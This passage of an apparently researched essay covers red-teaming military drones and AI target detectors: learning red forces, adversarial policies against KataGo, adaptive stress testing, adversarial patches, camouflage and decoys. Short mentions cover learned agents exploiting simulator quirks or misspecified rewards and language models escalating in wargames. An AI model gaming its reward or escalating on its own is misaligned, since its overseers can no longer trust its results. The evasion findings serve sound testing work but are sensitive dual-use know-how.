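| Behaved intelligently | 2.86 | 2.96 | Equivalent |
| Tested blue's tactical skills | 3.81 | 3.63 | Equivalent |

Scores were equivalent on six of the nine statements. The machine-generated teams scored higher on the two that differed, which Toubman took as a sign that they were more challenging. He concludes that the generated models are valid for training "to a moderate extent."

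That seems fair, but "equivalent" is a loose standard here. Two sets of models counted as equivalent if the difference between their average scores fell within a margin, which ranged from about 0.6 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale for these six statements. The margin widens when scores are few or scattered, so disagreement among the assessors made equivalence easier to reach. The assessors agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.65, and some complained that the questionnaire relied on gut feeling, though they had been trained to use measurable criteria. The generated models also consisted largely of the professionals' own rules, which makes similar scores less surprising.

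Nobody compared either set of models with a real opponent. The hand-written scripts were the standard, and when instructors rated how often the scripts' behavior was intelligent, the average was slightly below "sometimes." Toubman had considered measuring whether pilots improved more after training against one set or the other, but this raised new difficulties, such as which task to train and how to measure performance.

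Experienced officers can still catch many errors, such as a tank that swerves around small cars or drives through a building to turn a corner. A red force that makes such errors is useless for testing. But experts may also judge a behavior implausible when it would be effective against the system under test. One of Toubman's assessors called some of the generated maneuvers interesting for training but unrealistic, because they seemed to offer no direct tactical advantage. The assessor may well have been right, since learning software often exploits quirks of a simulation, but a Go master would probably have said much the same about the programs that beat KataGo.

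Experts know how past opponents behaved against past weapons. If a drone is the first to find launchers by their engine heat, no one has watched a crew try to escape it. An officer who approves the script can say that the simulated crew follows its doctrine and drives like people under fire, but can only guess what a real crew would do after losing its second launcher.

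## Simulation experiments with red forces that learn

If programmers let a simulated crew's software change with experience, the crew can learn how to respond to losing a launcher. This idea dates back to at least 2008, when Hamilton, Long and colleagues, in *The Application of Commercial Gaming Technology to Adaptive Adversarial Behaviors*, added snipers, suicide bombers and other lone attackers to a test-bed version of OneSAF. The software rated each attacker's performance, adjusted traits such as its fear and resolve, and could carry the new values into the next run. But designers had written all the behaviors beforehand. Other methods let red forces depart further from the behaviors people wrote.

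### Dynamic scripting

Dynamic scripting, which produced the machine-generated red fighters in Toubman's thesis, comes from video games. Designers write a collection of if-then rules and give each the same starting weight. Before each fight, the algorithm randomly draws a fixed number of rules to form a script, favoring those with higher weights. Afterwards, it raises the weights of the rules the script used if the fight went well and lowers them if it went badly.

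Suppose a launcher crew has four hiding rules, each with a weight of 50, and draws one per mission. A rule's chance of being drawn is proportional to its weight, so each starts at 25 percent. In a simplified version, a win adds 50 to a rule's weight and a loss subtracts 25. If the crew survives under nets and then loses a launcher in a barn, the nets rule has a weight of 100 out of 225, so its chance rises to 44 percent, and the barn rule's chance falls to 11 percent.

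The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) has worked on this method for years. In *Improving Air-to-Air Combat Behavior Through Transparent Machine Learning*, Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues (2014) had two learning fighters attack one scripted fighter, which switched tactics at random whenever it lost. Each learner drew six rules from a set of 31. After the first 100 fights, the pair won an average of 53 percent of fights, or 63 percent if the two aircraft could exchange messages about what they were doing. That is modest for two against one, though a fight counted as a loss if the enemy hit either aircraft.

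An officer can read the rules such a pair has learned. In the pair without messages, the rule with the most weight was for both aircraft to fly at right angles to the enemy's radar, a known way to avoid detection. Small changes in the enemy's behavior also affected how fast the pair learned. Against one evasive tactic, the pair without messages needed 109 fights on average to reach an 80 percent win rate, but it needed 201 when the enemy flew the same patrol in the opposite direction.

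A second experiment, in 2016, tested how well learning aircraft cope when the enemy changes. In *Rapid Adaptation of Air Combat Behaviour*, Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues took an expert-written tactic for two aircraft and added alternatives for some of its steps. Without learning, the experts' tactic won 46 percent of fights against a copy of itself and 13 percent against a tactic designed to beat it. The learning pair won around 50 percent against both and peaked at 80 percent. Each point on the learning curves averages ten repetitions, so that peak represents eight wins out of ten. When the enemy switched tactics, the pair's win rate dropped at once, and it needed about 30 more fights to reach a new peak.

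Toubman later found that win rates rose by 12.6 percent when the reward depended less on luck than one based only on winning or losing. Pairs that started with rules learned against one opponent also did better against two opponents than pairs that started with none. Dynamic scripting only recombines existing rules, however, so a crew will never use a barn unless its rule base includes a rule for doing so.

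### Reinforcement learning and self-play

Reinforcement learning can produce behavior that nobody scripted. The red force has a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training searches for the policy with the highest average total reward over a whole engagement. A launcher crew might earn 1 point for each rocket fired and lose 5 when the drone nominates it as a target. The algorithm runs many simulated engagements and makes the actions that led to high totals more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network stores the policy, so there is no list of rules to read.

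*Are We Machine Learning Yet?* (van Oijen and Toubman of NLR, 2021) describes this as a change in the programmer's job, from writing how a force should behave to specifying what it should achieve. The specification still needs care, because a crew that loses points for nominations and earns none for firing will learn to stay in the barn all day.

Van Oijen and Toubman also looked at the websites of nine simulation packages, including OneSAF, and found no mention of machine learning. A NATO research group had reached a similar result six years earlier, as Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues (2016) reported in *Modeling CGF Behavior with Machine Learning Techniques*. One reason was that training needs many engagements, but some packages could not run faster than real time and others became inaccurate when they did. Researchers therefore built their own simulated worlds, and behavior learned in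 one did not transfer easily to another. NLR also built its own lightweight simulator, where it trained formation flying with a neural network and combat with dynamic scripting.

Defense simulators have since started to catch up. *Lattice Annotated Temporal (LAT) Logic for Non-Markovian Reasoning* (2025) describes an AFSIM experiment in which a red team with a learned policy fights a blue team with a fixed one. ITEC's *From scripted to adaptive* (2026), a session listing for an April military training conference, advertises self-learning red forces for existing simulators.

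A fixed blue side suits testers, who want to know how a particular drone performs against an enemy who has studied it. Developers who want a strong all-round player use self-play instead, in which both sides learn. Self-play can cycle through the same tactics. For example, the crew learns to use nets, the drone's software learns to spot nets, the crew switches to decoys, and the software then adapts to decoys so closely that it no longer recognises a launcher in the open. One solution is to keep frozen copies of earlier players and train against the whole population. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached a very high level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, used such a population, called a league, in which some players trained only to find weaknesses in the others.

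### AlphaDogfight and Air Combat Evolution

The best-known demonstration of learned combat behavior is the AlphaDogfight Trials, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In the finals in August 2020, eight teams' programs flew simulated F-16s against each other with guns only. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0. The programs always knew exactly where their opponent was, which real sensors cannot guarantee. Heron's program also made head-on gun attacks that Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision.

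Learned pilots from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program first flew a real aircraft, the X-62A, in December 2022. In September 2023 the X-62A fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board. DARPA did not announce who won, but it reported that the teams had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, which suggests how much a simulator can differ from a real aircraft. The program aimed to develop autonomous pilots, but van Oijen and Toubman point out that the same techniques could supply opponents for training.

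### Opponents trained against one player

An adversarial policy is a strategy learned by training against one opponent whose own strategy is fixed. In 2020 Adam Gleave and colleagues took a simulated humanoid that had learned to run past a blocker, fixed its strategy, and trained a new blocker against it. The new blocker usually won by crumpling to the ground in odd poses, without getting in the runner's way. The runner did much better when the researchers hid the blocker's position from it, so seeing the poses had been enough to disrupt its running.

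The attack lured the Go program KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which it failed to defend until too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the attack and in 2023 beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. Besides training KataGo on positions from the attack, Tseng and colleagues tried two other defenses. They alternated for several rounds between training attackers and training KataGo to resist them, and they replaced KataGo's neural network with one of a different design. New attackers beat both versions.

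A launcher crew might likewise adopt a trick that only a computer could have discovered, if the trick were simple enough to carry out with trucks and nets.

### Searching for bad scenarios

Some methods search over scenarios without training the red force. An evolutionary search starts with a population of scenarios, for example different spacings and engine temperatures for launchers and decoys. It runs them all, keeps those in which the drone does worst, mixes and slightly alters them, and repeats. The same approach can produce tactics. Toubman and colleagues describe a 1998 study that began with equal losses on both sides of an air battle and evolved tactics that destroyed every enemy aircraft without loss. Evolutionary search can take many runs, and another group they cite needed about 100,000 simulations for its results to settle. Bayesian search reduces the number of runs by fitting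 a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts the drone's score in untried scenarios and how uncertain each prediction is, and the search next runs a scenario with a low predicted score or high uncertainty.

Both kinds of search may turn up failures that would hardly ever happen. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure. Let sₜ be the state of the simulation at step t, and xₜ a disturbance, meaning anything uncertain that happens at that step, such as a gust of wind or a driver's turn. The probability of that disturbance is p(xₜ | sₜ). E is the set of states that count as failure. For a run of n steps, the method tries to

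maximize p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁), subject to sₙ ∈ E.

Suppose the drone can miss a launcher in two ways. In the first, the truck carrying the launcher joins a line of farm traffic (probability 0.2), the crew switches off the engine at the next stop (0.5) and fog drifts in (0.4), for a combined probability of 0.04. In the second, the truck stays on an open road (0.6), the drone flies directly overhead (0.6) and the camera cuts out for a few seconds (0.01), for a combined probability of 0.0036. The search should return the first sequence because it is more likely.

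The method uses reinforcement learning, and the learner controls the disturbances. At each step the learner's reward is log p(xₜ | sₜ), so unlikely events lower its total more than likely ones. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, the sum of these rewards reflects how likely the whole sequence of disturbances is. A run that ends in failure receives a fixed bonus. A run that does not receives a penalty that grows with its distance from failure, which guides early attempts toward failure.

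Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. A failure meant that two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For each search, the simulator places two aircraft on courses likely to bring them together, based on radar data from American airspace. Every simulated second, the search picks a number that fixes the simulator's random draws, which determine how the pilots steer when they have no instructions. The encounter ends at a failure or after 50 steps. The search then scores it and starts again from the same positions. It records its choices in a branching tree, mostly follows branches that have scored well, and sometimes tries one it has rarely visited. After 2,000 rounds it returns the best path it has seen.

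In one of these paths, the two aircraft turn toward each other while changing altitude. ACAS X issues instructions, but the simulated pilots take five seconds to respond. During the delay the aircraft cross in altitude, so the one told to climb starts climbing from below the other. ACAS X then reverses the instructions, but too late for the pilots to carry them out, and the aircraft come too close 36 seconds into the encounter.

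The searches found a failure in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. In a timed comparison on two-aircraft encounters, plain random sampling found none. In some of the three-aircraft failures, conflicting messages left all three aircraft holding the same vertical speed, a problem the developers already knew about and were working on. The researchers started with aircraft already likely to collide and then searched for failures, so these figures are not accident rates. When a search found no failure, they couldn't tell whether none existed or the search had missed one.

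A variant of the method tests two systems on the same encounters and looks for cases where only one fails. Across 2,700 encounters, it found 28 failures that only ACAS X had and 39 that only its predecessor had. An army choosing between two drones could use the same comparison to find the situations in which each performs worse, which average scores would hide.

Adaptive stress testing has spread beyond research papers. A 2025 JuliaCon talk, *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems*, taught safety validation, or "stress testing", from a new textbook. But Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, caution that adaptive stress testing needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario and can settle on a failure that is likelier than similar ones but not the likeliest overall. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle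 Validation* adds that the method tends to find failures that no system could have avoided, and to find the same types repeatedly.

For military tests, the hardest part to supply is p. Testers can estimate the probability of fog from weather records. The probability that a crew hides in farm traffic depends on what the crew has learned, and it rises once hiding there saves launchers. The method fits civilians better, since they are not trying to beat the drone. One of Koren and colleagues' examples is a self-driving car at a crosswalk. The search controls a pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors, and it is penalized for unusual behavior. Applied to the drone, the search could look for the most ordinary sequence of movements that gets a farmer nominated as a target.

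### Language models as enemy commanders

Defense laboratories have also begun to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to play the enemy. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) announced its GenWar Lab in a 2025 news release. According to Army Times' *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming* (2025), AI agents there would play staff advisers or enemy leaders. The laboratory's software, described in Johns Hopkins APL's *GenWar Sim*, connects language models to AFSIM. A player types an order in plain English, and the software converts it into detailed inputs for AFSIM, which calculates the physical result. NextGen Defense, a trade publication, reports that the laboratory is adapting its tools to classified networks, where they can use sensitive data about adversaries to model enemy behavior more precisely.

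The armed services are interested in using AI in wargames. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reported in October that Marines and members of other services would play against an AI-controlled adversary in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. On November 30, a senior Air Force official predicted that AI would transform military wargames (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*).

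Unlike the learners described above, a language model has usually had no practice against the drone, but it was trained on a great deal of what people have written about war. It might therefore suggest parking the launchers in a car wash, which an algorithm limited to nets and decoys could not do. Testers would then need a simulator that includes a car wash to learn whether the idea works. The model can also explain its choices in plain language, though the explanation may not match what actually produced them.

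It is less clear that such a model behaves like an enemy officer. Schneider and McSpadden (2026), in *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen*, discuss why AI models tend to escalate when the stakes are open-ended. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI players act for two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute, and argue that nobody yet knows where the escalation comes from. These games concern crises between states, but the same tendency could affect a drone test. A red commander who escalates too readily fires more rockets than a cautious one, which exposes more launchers to the drone.

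Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that even a model that mirrored human decisions in a wargame would not capture how weird people are. That is a strong objection to replacing human players in games meant to study human judgment. It matters less to a tester who wants a long list of things a crew might try, because a suggestion can be useful even if no officer would have thought of it.

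### Keeping learned opponents realistic

Learned opponents are valuable because they try tactics that script writers leave out, but some of these tactics are useless for testing. Some may be impossible for a real army, such as moving every launcher at the exact moment the drone's camera turns away. Others may be unacceptable to one, such as sacrificing nine crews to save a tenth. Learned opponents can also win by exploiting errors in the simulator, such as a hedge that blocks the drone's camera but lets a launcher drive through it.

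Experiments with red forces that learn are also hard to repeat and explain. Training involves chance, so two training runs against the same drone may find different weaknesses. Red forces that keep learning during a test spoil comparisons between versions of the drone. Analysts cannot trace a neural network's decisions to doctrine as they can a script's.

Testers can use doctrine or intelligence to constrain red. Dynamic scripting does this automatically, since every rule comes from an expert. Van Oijen and Toubman note that the more a learner has to follow human rules, the less it can discover. It seems better to limit what a simulated crew can know and physically do than which tactics it may choose. The crew should detect the drone only by sight or sound, run out of fuel, and need twenty minutes to inflate a decoy. Testers should want to know about any tactic it finds within these limits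 that doctrine does not mention.

Another remedy is imitation, in which software learns from recordings of people. Toubman and colleagues suggest in their paper for the NATO group that this could pick up patterns experts are unaware of. It would also help with a problem they saw in models built from doctrine, which can behave too well to be realistic. But recordings of an enemy are scarce, and those that exist show the enemy facing older weapons. Testers could start with imitation and then let the crew learn within limits, so that it begins with human habits and changes them only when it gains by doing so.

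Testers can make tests repeatable again by storing the red force's learned behavior once training ends and running it unchanged against every version of the drone, as van Oijen and Toubman propose for training simulators. The stored library should hold many opponents, from different training runs and methods, so that the drone cannot pass by learning the habits of one. Each new version of the drone also needs a red force that trains against it from scratch, because KataGo's training against known attacks did not protect it from new ones.

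### What a win rate means

Toubman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which a neural network learned to win 93 percent of simulated dogfights against one scripted opponent. It never won more than 40 percent against trainee pilots, and it won fewer than 10 percent against experienced pilots. A win rate can therefore be accurate for the opponent it was measured against but carry over poorly to others.

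When a learned crew beats the drone, a damaging tactic exists in the simulator. If the drone detects 35 percent of the crew's launchers, for example, its worst-case detection rate in that simulation is 35 percent or lower, because the best enemy tactic would do at least as much damage. This result doesn't show how often a real enemy would use the tactic or whether the simulator's physics are right. A team can check the physics by trying the tactic on a range.

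The evidence is weaker when the drone wins. If it still detects 80 percent of launchers after the crew has trained, the result shows only that one algorithm, with a given reward and amount of computing time, failed to find better tactics. Another might succeed, as the later attackers did against KataGo. Reports of such results should therefore give the number of practice engagements, what the crew could observe, and which tactics it could use. An 80 percent detection rate is much stronger evidence for the drone if the crew had a million attempts and could use barns, decoys and civilian traffic than if it had a thousand attempts and only nets.

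## Camouflage and decoys in experiments and in war

A simulated launcher crew may learn that decoys work against the drone, but this will hold on a real battlefield only if real decoys affect a real camera as the simulated ones did. Researchers check this by putting nets, printed patterns and dummy vehicles in front of cameras. Soldiers in Ukraine also check it every day, but they record the results less well.

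### How deception works on a detector

The drone's recognition software is a detector. It marks the regions of an image that may contain a vehicle or a person, gives each a confidence score, and reports those that score above a threshold the developers set.

Nets and branches hide a launcher from the drone by lowering its score below the threshold. A decoy is a harmless object that scores high enough for the drone to report it. Moving the threshold cannot solve both problems, because a lower one detects more launchers under nets but also reports more decoys and tractors.

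An enemy can also exploit a shortcut, a feature that usually accompanied the target in the training pictures but does not make something a target. For example, if most launchers in those pictures had just driven into position, the software may look for hot engines, and a stove inside a decoy is then enough to fool it.

To measure how well a net hides a launcher, testers have to film the launcher in the same place with and without the net. Someone on the ground must record where every launcher stood, because the drone's log leaves out the ones it missed. Filming the launcher under a plain tarpaulin the size of the net also shows whether the net's design matters or any covering would do.

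To measure the effect of decoys, testers need real launchers and decoys in the same area, in a plausible ratio. Suppose the software reports 90 percent of launchers, and also reports 60 percent of decoys as launchers. With ten launchers and five decoys, nine of its 12 reports are correct. With 30 decoys instead of five, nine of its 27 reports are correct.

Finding a shortcut takes cases that separate the feature from the target. These invented figures show how often the software reports each vehicle as a launcher:

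| Vehicle | Engine hot | Engine cold |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 90% | 20% |
| Farm tractor | 70% | 5% |

The results for cold launchers and hot tractors show that the software mostly responds to heat. A test with only hot launchers and cold tractors would miss this and yield 90 percent and 5 percent, which looks excellent.

### Camouflaged vehicles in photographs

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues, mostly at the Dutch research institute TNO, trained a detector to identify 15 types of military vehicle, using 360 photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles. They scored it out of 100 by mean average precision, which combines how many vehicles it finds, how many of its detections are right and how closely its boxes fit the vehicles. It scored 86.6 on new pictures of uncamouflaged vehicles but only 56.8 on 303 web pictures of vehicles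 under real camouflage.

The score was 54.1 for vehicles under foliage, 60.4 under netting and 75.4 under multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to work against other sensors as well as the eye. The researchers attribute the differences to branches and nets breaking up a vehicle's outline, while multi-spectral material mostly changes its surface.

Most of the pictures were close-ups from the ground, with the vehicles in plain view, so the detector's main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart. The reconnaissance drone could make the same kind of mistake and report a howitzer as a tank. The experiment is much less useful for estimating how many vehicles a drone would miss from fifteen hundred meters.

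Stein and colleagues then used an AI image editor to add camouflage to the training photographs, and retrained the detector on both real and edited pictures. Its score on camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9, recovering about 44 percent of the loss, and its score on uncamouflaged vehicles held steady. Drawing black bars across the vehicles instead raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 62.6, so part of the gain came from training on partly covered vehicles.

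The image editor drew convincing branches and nets but poor multi-spectral camouflage. With its pictures in the training set, the score on multi-spectral camouflage fell to 70.9, a drop about as large as the variation between training runs. After the researchers tuned the editor on 14 pairs of pictures, the score recovered to 76.5. Testers who simulate camouflage face the same limit, because their software may draw nets well but specialized military fabrics badly.

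### Printed patterns, on screen and outdoors

An adversarial pattern is a design that a computer has adjusted until a detector's confidence falls. It looks to a person like a garish sticker or shirt. Researchers can paste it into thousands of digital images with very little effort, so most evidence about such patterns comes from digital tests.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared patterns on screen with printed copies, using full knowledge of the detector they were attacking. On screen, strips around a car cut the detector's confidence by 86 percent on average, and a pattern on the roof cut it by 73 percent. They also report results for printed patterns on three cars, filmed from the height of a ten-story building and from a drone at about 60 meters. In the street scene, the roof pattern cut confidence by 66 to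 80 percent, but the strips cut it by only 57 percent in one case and 25 percent in another. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on exact placement, whereas a roof pattern moves with the car.

A tester who had ranked the two layouts on screen would therefore have prepared for the wrong one. In the on-screen tests, the detector's accuracy score was 56 on plain cars, 20 with a random pattern on the roof and 6 with the computed pattern. The random pattern lowered the score nearly three quarters as much as the computed one did, though it had considerably less of the computed pattern's effect on the detector's confidence.

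*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) compares adversarial decals with ordinary ones of the same size throughout. In simulated aerial images, the adversarial decals made detectors miss 3 to 7 percent of the vehicles they otherwise found, but the ordinary decals produced between half and nine tenths of that effect. The adversarial decals worked better on software that labels an image pixel by pixel, though the effect weakened with height. Seen from nearly overhead, one decal succeeded 69 percent of the time at 19 to 30 meters and 4 percent at 50 to 63 meters.

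Their work also helps explain why pictures of these attacks can look so impressive. When they fitted a separate printable decal to each of 24 images, the software lost the vehicle every time, but an enemy crew cannot print a new decal for each frame of a drone's video. A single decal designed for every vehicle and height succeeded on 42 percent of the same images.

Shrestha and colleagues then printed a decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them with and without it. In the 21 pairs that matched the simulated heights, the decal never worked. A decal with a true success rate of 13.3 percent would have a 5 percent chance of failing 21 times in a row, since (1 − 0.133)²¹ ≈ 0.05. The test therefore rules out rates much above 13 percent but cannot exclude the 12 percent they had measured in simulation. They estimate that a conclusive test would need about a hundred pairs.

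Small models are common in this research, so "real-world" in a paper's title or abstract may refer to tests on a model car. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used cars at 1:24 scale. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66 to 73 percent on a 1:18 model, lower than in simulation, and attributes the gap mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) projected images onto 18-centimeter models and took too few pictures for a reliable accuracy score. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) covered a full-size Audi.

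Clothing with computed patterns has done better, at least against cameras that film people walking nearby. In *AdvTiles* (2026), one such pattern hid its wearer from person detectors more than 90 percent of the time at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage clothing had almost no effect.

### Eight Marines and a robot

The best-known field demonstration used no computed pattern. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes it in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. DARPA's Squad X program was developing robots and sensors to warn infantry squads of people approaching. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to give its developers training data. On the seventh day, the Marines tried to reach and touch the robot without being detected.

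All eight Marines succeeded. According to Business Insider, the robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, so they had open ground to cross. Two somersaulted for 300 meters. Two others crept up under a cardboard box, giggling, and one stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked. The system could recognize a walking person, but none of these Marines looked like a person walking.

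A conventional test on data held back from the six days would probably have missed the problem, because that data would also have shown Marines walking. The Marines found the weakness because they could choose their own behavior and wanted to win, and their six days in front of the robot may have helped.

The result is harder to quantify. Eight successes in eight tries would imply an evasion rate of at least 69 percent, by the same arithmetic as for the decals, if the tries had been independent, but two men shared a box. The demonstration also involved one early system, in one place, on one day. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and detectors have improved a great deal since then. The method is still useful, and it takes a squad a week.

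### Decoys in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine use decoys on a large scale. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported, citing Ukrainian and American officials, that wooden copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within weeks. Russia has mixed cheap decoy drones, such as the plywood and foam Gerbera, into its raids since 2024. Later in 2024 the Associated Press reported that unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones aimed at Ukraine. Decoys use up defenders' ammunition and attention, and defenders cannot safely ignore them because some carry small warheads.

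Russia also uses inflatable aircraft, tanks and air defense systems as decoys, some of them from China, according to *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (Militarnyi, 2026). *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reports that the Chinese supply is growing and that the models are meant to lure Ukrainian drones. Some decoys now seem intended to fool software as well as human operators. *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) describes mannequins that an AI system could mistake for real soldiers.

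On December 2, Defense Express reported in *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (2026) that Russian forces were placing deliberately visible dummy weapons near much better hidden real ones. A dummy used this way only has to hold the drone operator's attention while the real launcher sits under a net nearby, so it need not be a perfect copy.

Deceivers also try to fool more than one sense. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recalls that his first mission in a command post at Pokrovsk, in January 2025, was to make a fake radio call because the Russians were listening. A poor decoy in a village becomes more convincing if the drone's operator has just heard on the radio that a battery is moving there.

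The best figures on how fast armies adapt concern jamming. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the American Excalibur guided shell hit its targets 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after the Russians had adapted their jammers, it hit 6 percent of the time. Visual deception may change at a different pace, but an army that can adapt its jammers in six weeks can presumably also buy inflatable decoy tanks in that time.

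Reports from the war show that armies consider decoys worth using, but the reports cannot be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody publishes how many decoys were deployed and how many drew fire. The reports are also selective. The dummies that Ukrainian operators describe are usually ones they recognized, and they may record a dummy that fooled them as a destroyed launcher. Officials who boast about their own decoys have the opposite bias, toward decoys that worked.

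Still, the evidence from the war, the Marines and the photographs all points to the importance of shape. Foliage and nets, which break up a vehicle's outline, did the most harm to Stein and colleagues' detector, while ordinary camouflage clothing, which leaves a person's shape alone, did little. The Marines changed their outlines, and inflatable tanks and mannequins supply false ones. Computed patterns are an exception because they work by changing the look of a surface, but their effect is much less certain when seen from the air than when worn by a pedestrian. A test team with a small budget should probably spend it on nets, dummies and inventive soldiers before printed patterns.

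### Programs that test against deception

In 2019, DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a program that funded defenses and public tools to measure them. One tool, Armory, runs attacks and defenses under the same conditions so that researchers can compare them. Another, APRICOT, is a collection of more than a thousand photographs of printed adversarial patterns in public places. These tools let outsiders check claims of robustness, but a fixed collection of photographs cannot show how an adversary would respond to a defense.

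DARPA's later program, SABER, tests attacks on AI in the field. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have typically tested such attacks under "relatively pristine control" compared with a battlefield, so the risks to military systems remain largely unknown. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a briefing for potential contractors, program manager Bastian (2025) said that the Defense Department had no testing ground where red teams could combine physical, digital and cyber attacks on AI.

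The plan has two nine-month exercises. In one, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle, and in the other it tries to make an autonomous drone fail its missions. The team may combine physical tricks with hacking, jamming and attacks on the AI model. It runs experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9, and its final score must be 40 percent higher than its first.

The score is

R = 1 / (w₁P + w₂T + w₃C),

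where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, both on a standard scale, and the weights w add up to 1. Suppose a vehicle that averages 20 kilometers an hour slows to 10 under attack, so P is 0.5. With T at 0.5, C at 0.3 and weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, R is 1/0.45, or 2.22. If the team then learns to prepare the same attack faster and T falls to 0.3, R rises to 2.5, although the vehicle slows no more than before.

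Counting the attacker's effort makes sense because an enemy crew must consider it too. But a single score can make it unclear which part improved, so a commander who wants to know how a vehicle will fare needs P separately.

The red team's information about its target will range from full access to almost none, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). That could help show how much an attack depends on inside knowledge, a question the printed patterns left open. The red team learns from one event to the next, but there is no back-and-forth with the blue team, and making the blue systems more robust is outside the program's scope. Because only the red team adapts, SABER involves more adaptation than most tests but less than a war.

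Little of this may become public, because contractors need DARPA's approval to publish and participants in the exercises need security clearances. In May 2026 the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract to develop physical attacks and join field tests, but its announcement contains no results.

Other Pentagon offices have tried to bring conditions from Ukraine to American ranges. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) describes a four-day trial that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, ran in Alaska in June 2025. Five companies flew drones and tested radios against simulated jammers. Most had never flown their systems outside a lab, and several struggled at first to hold targets and follow routes. Jamming caused some of these problems and immature technology the rest.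 Officials wanted to see whether the companies could improve their systems by the next day, and several made progress.

The trial's overnight repairs imitate the pace of the war better than a fixed timetable does. The trial reproduced jamming, which tests navigation and radio links, but a drone that passes may still be unable to tell a launcher from an inflatable decoy. Jamming is also harder to stage than decoys, because testers need approval to interfere with GPS or communications signals, while an inflatable launcher requires no radio license. The unit has set up a Range Strike Group to identify obstacles such as these approvals.

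### What simulated deception leaves out

Programmers tend to make simulated decoys too convincing or too obvious. If the decoys have the same shape and heat as a launcher, no software can tell them apart, and the test measures only how many decoys the programmer added. If the decoys are cold and the software looks for heat, the drone ignores them all. Real decoys fall in between, and how convincing they are depends on distance, angle, weather and how long the drone looks. A useful model would need to include those effects, measured with real decoys on a test range.

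Simulations also tend to treat each object separately, so they miss how a visible dummy can draw attention away from a hidden target. Suppose the drone's operator has time to check six objects per flight, and the software lists the most confident reports first. Eight conspicuous decoys fill all six places. The software might also report the launcher under its net, but the operator never reaches it. Testing nets on one day and decoys on another would not reveal this.

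The biggest omission is a deceiver who checks whether the deception worked. A crew that puts out a dummy watches whether the drone circles it and whether shells arrive. If nothing happens, the crew may move the dummy, warm it up or park a real truck beside it for an hour. A simulated dummy stays where the script put it. In most of the pattern experiments, researchers tuned a design, froze it and measured it once against an unchanging detector, so the score doesn't cover what happens after either side adapts.

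### How often deception fails

A defender of simpler tests can reply that real deception is often weak too. Shrestha and colleagues' printed decal failed in all 21 trials that counted. Patterns that work on one detector may have little effect on another, and an enemy seldom knows which one a drone uses. Somersaulting for 300 meters leaves a soldier dizzy, slow and unable to shoot, and any human sentry would notice a soldier disguised as a fir tree crossing a traffic circle.

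A drone also gets more than one look at a target. If a net hides a launcher on 60 percent of passes, and the passes are independent, the launcher stays hidden through five passes only 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent, of the time. Repeated passes help less if the drone always flies the same route, because it sees the launcher from nearly the same angle each time. A test should therefore measure how the result changes with repeated looks from different directions, since single pictures will make the drone seem weaker than it is.

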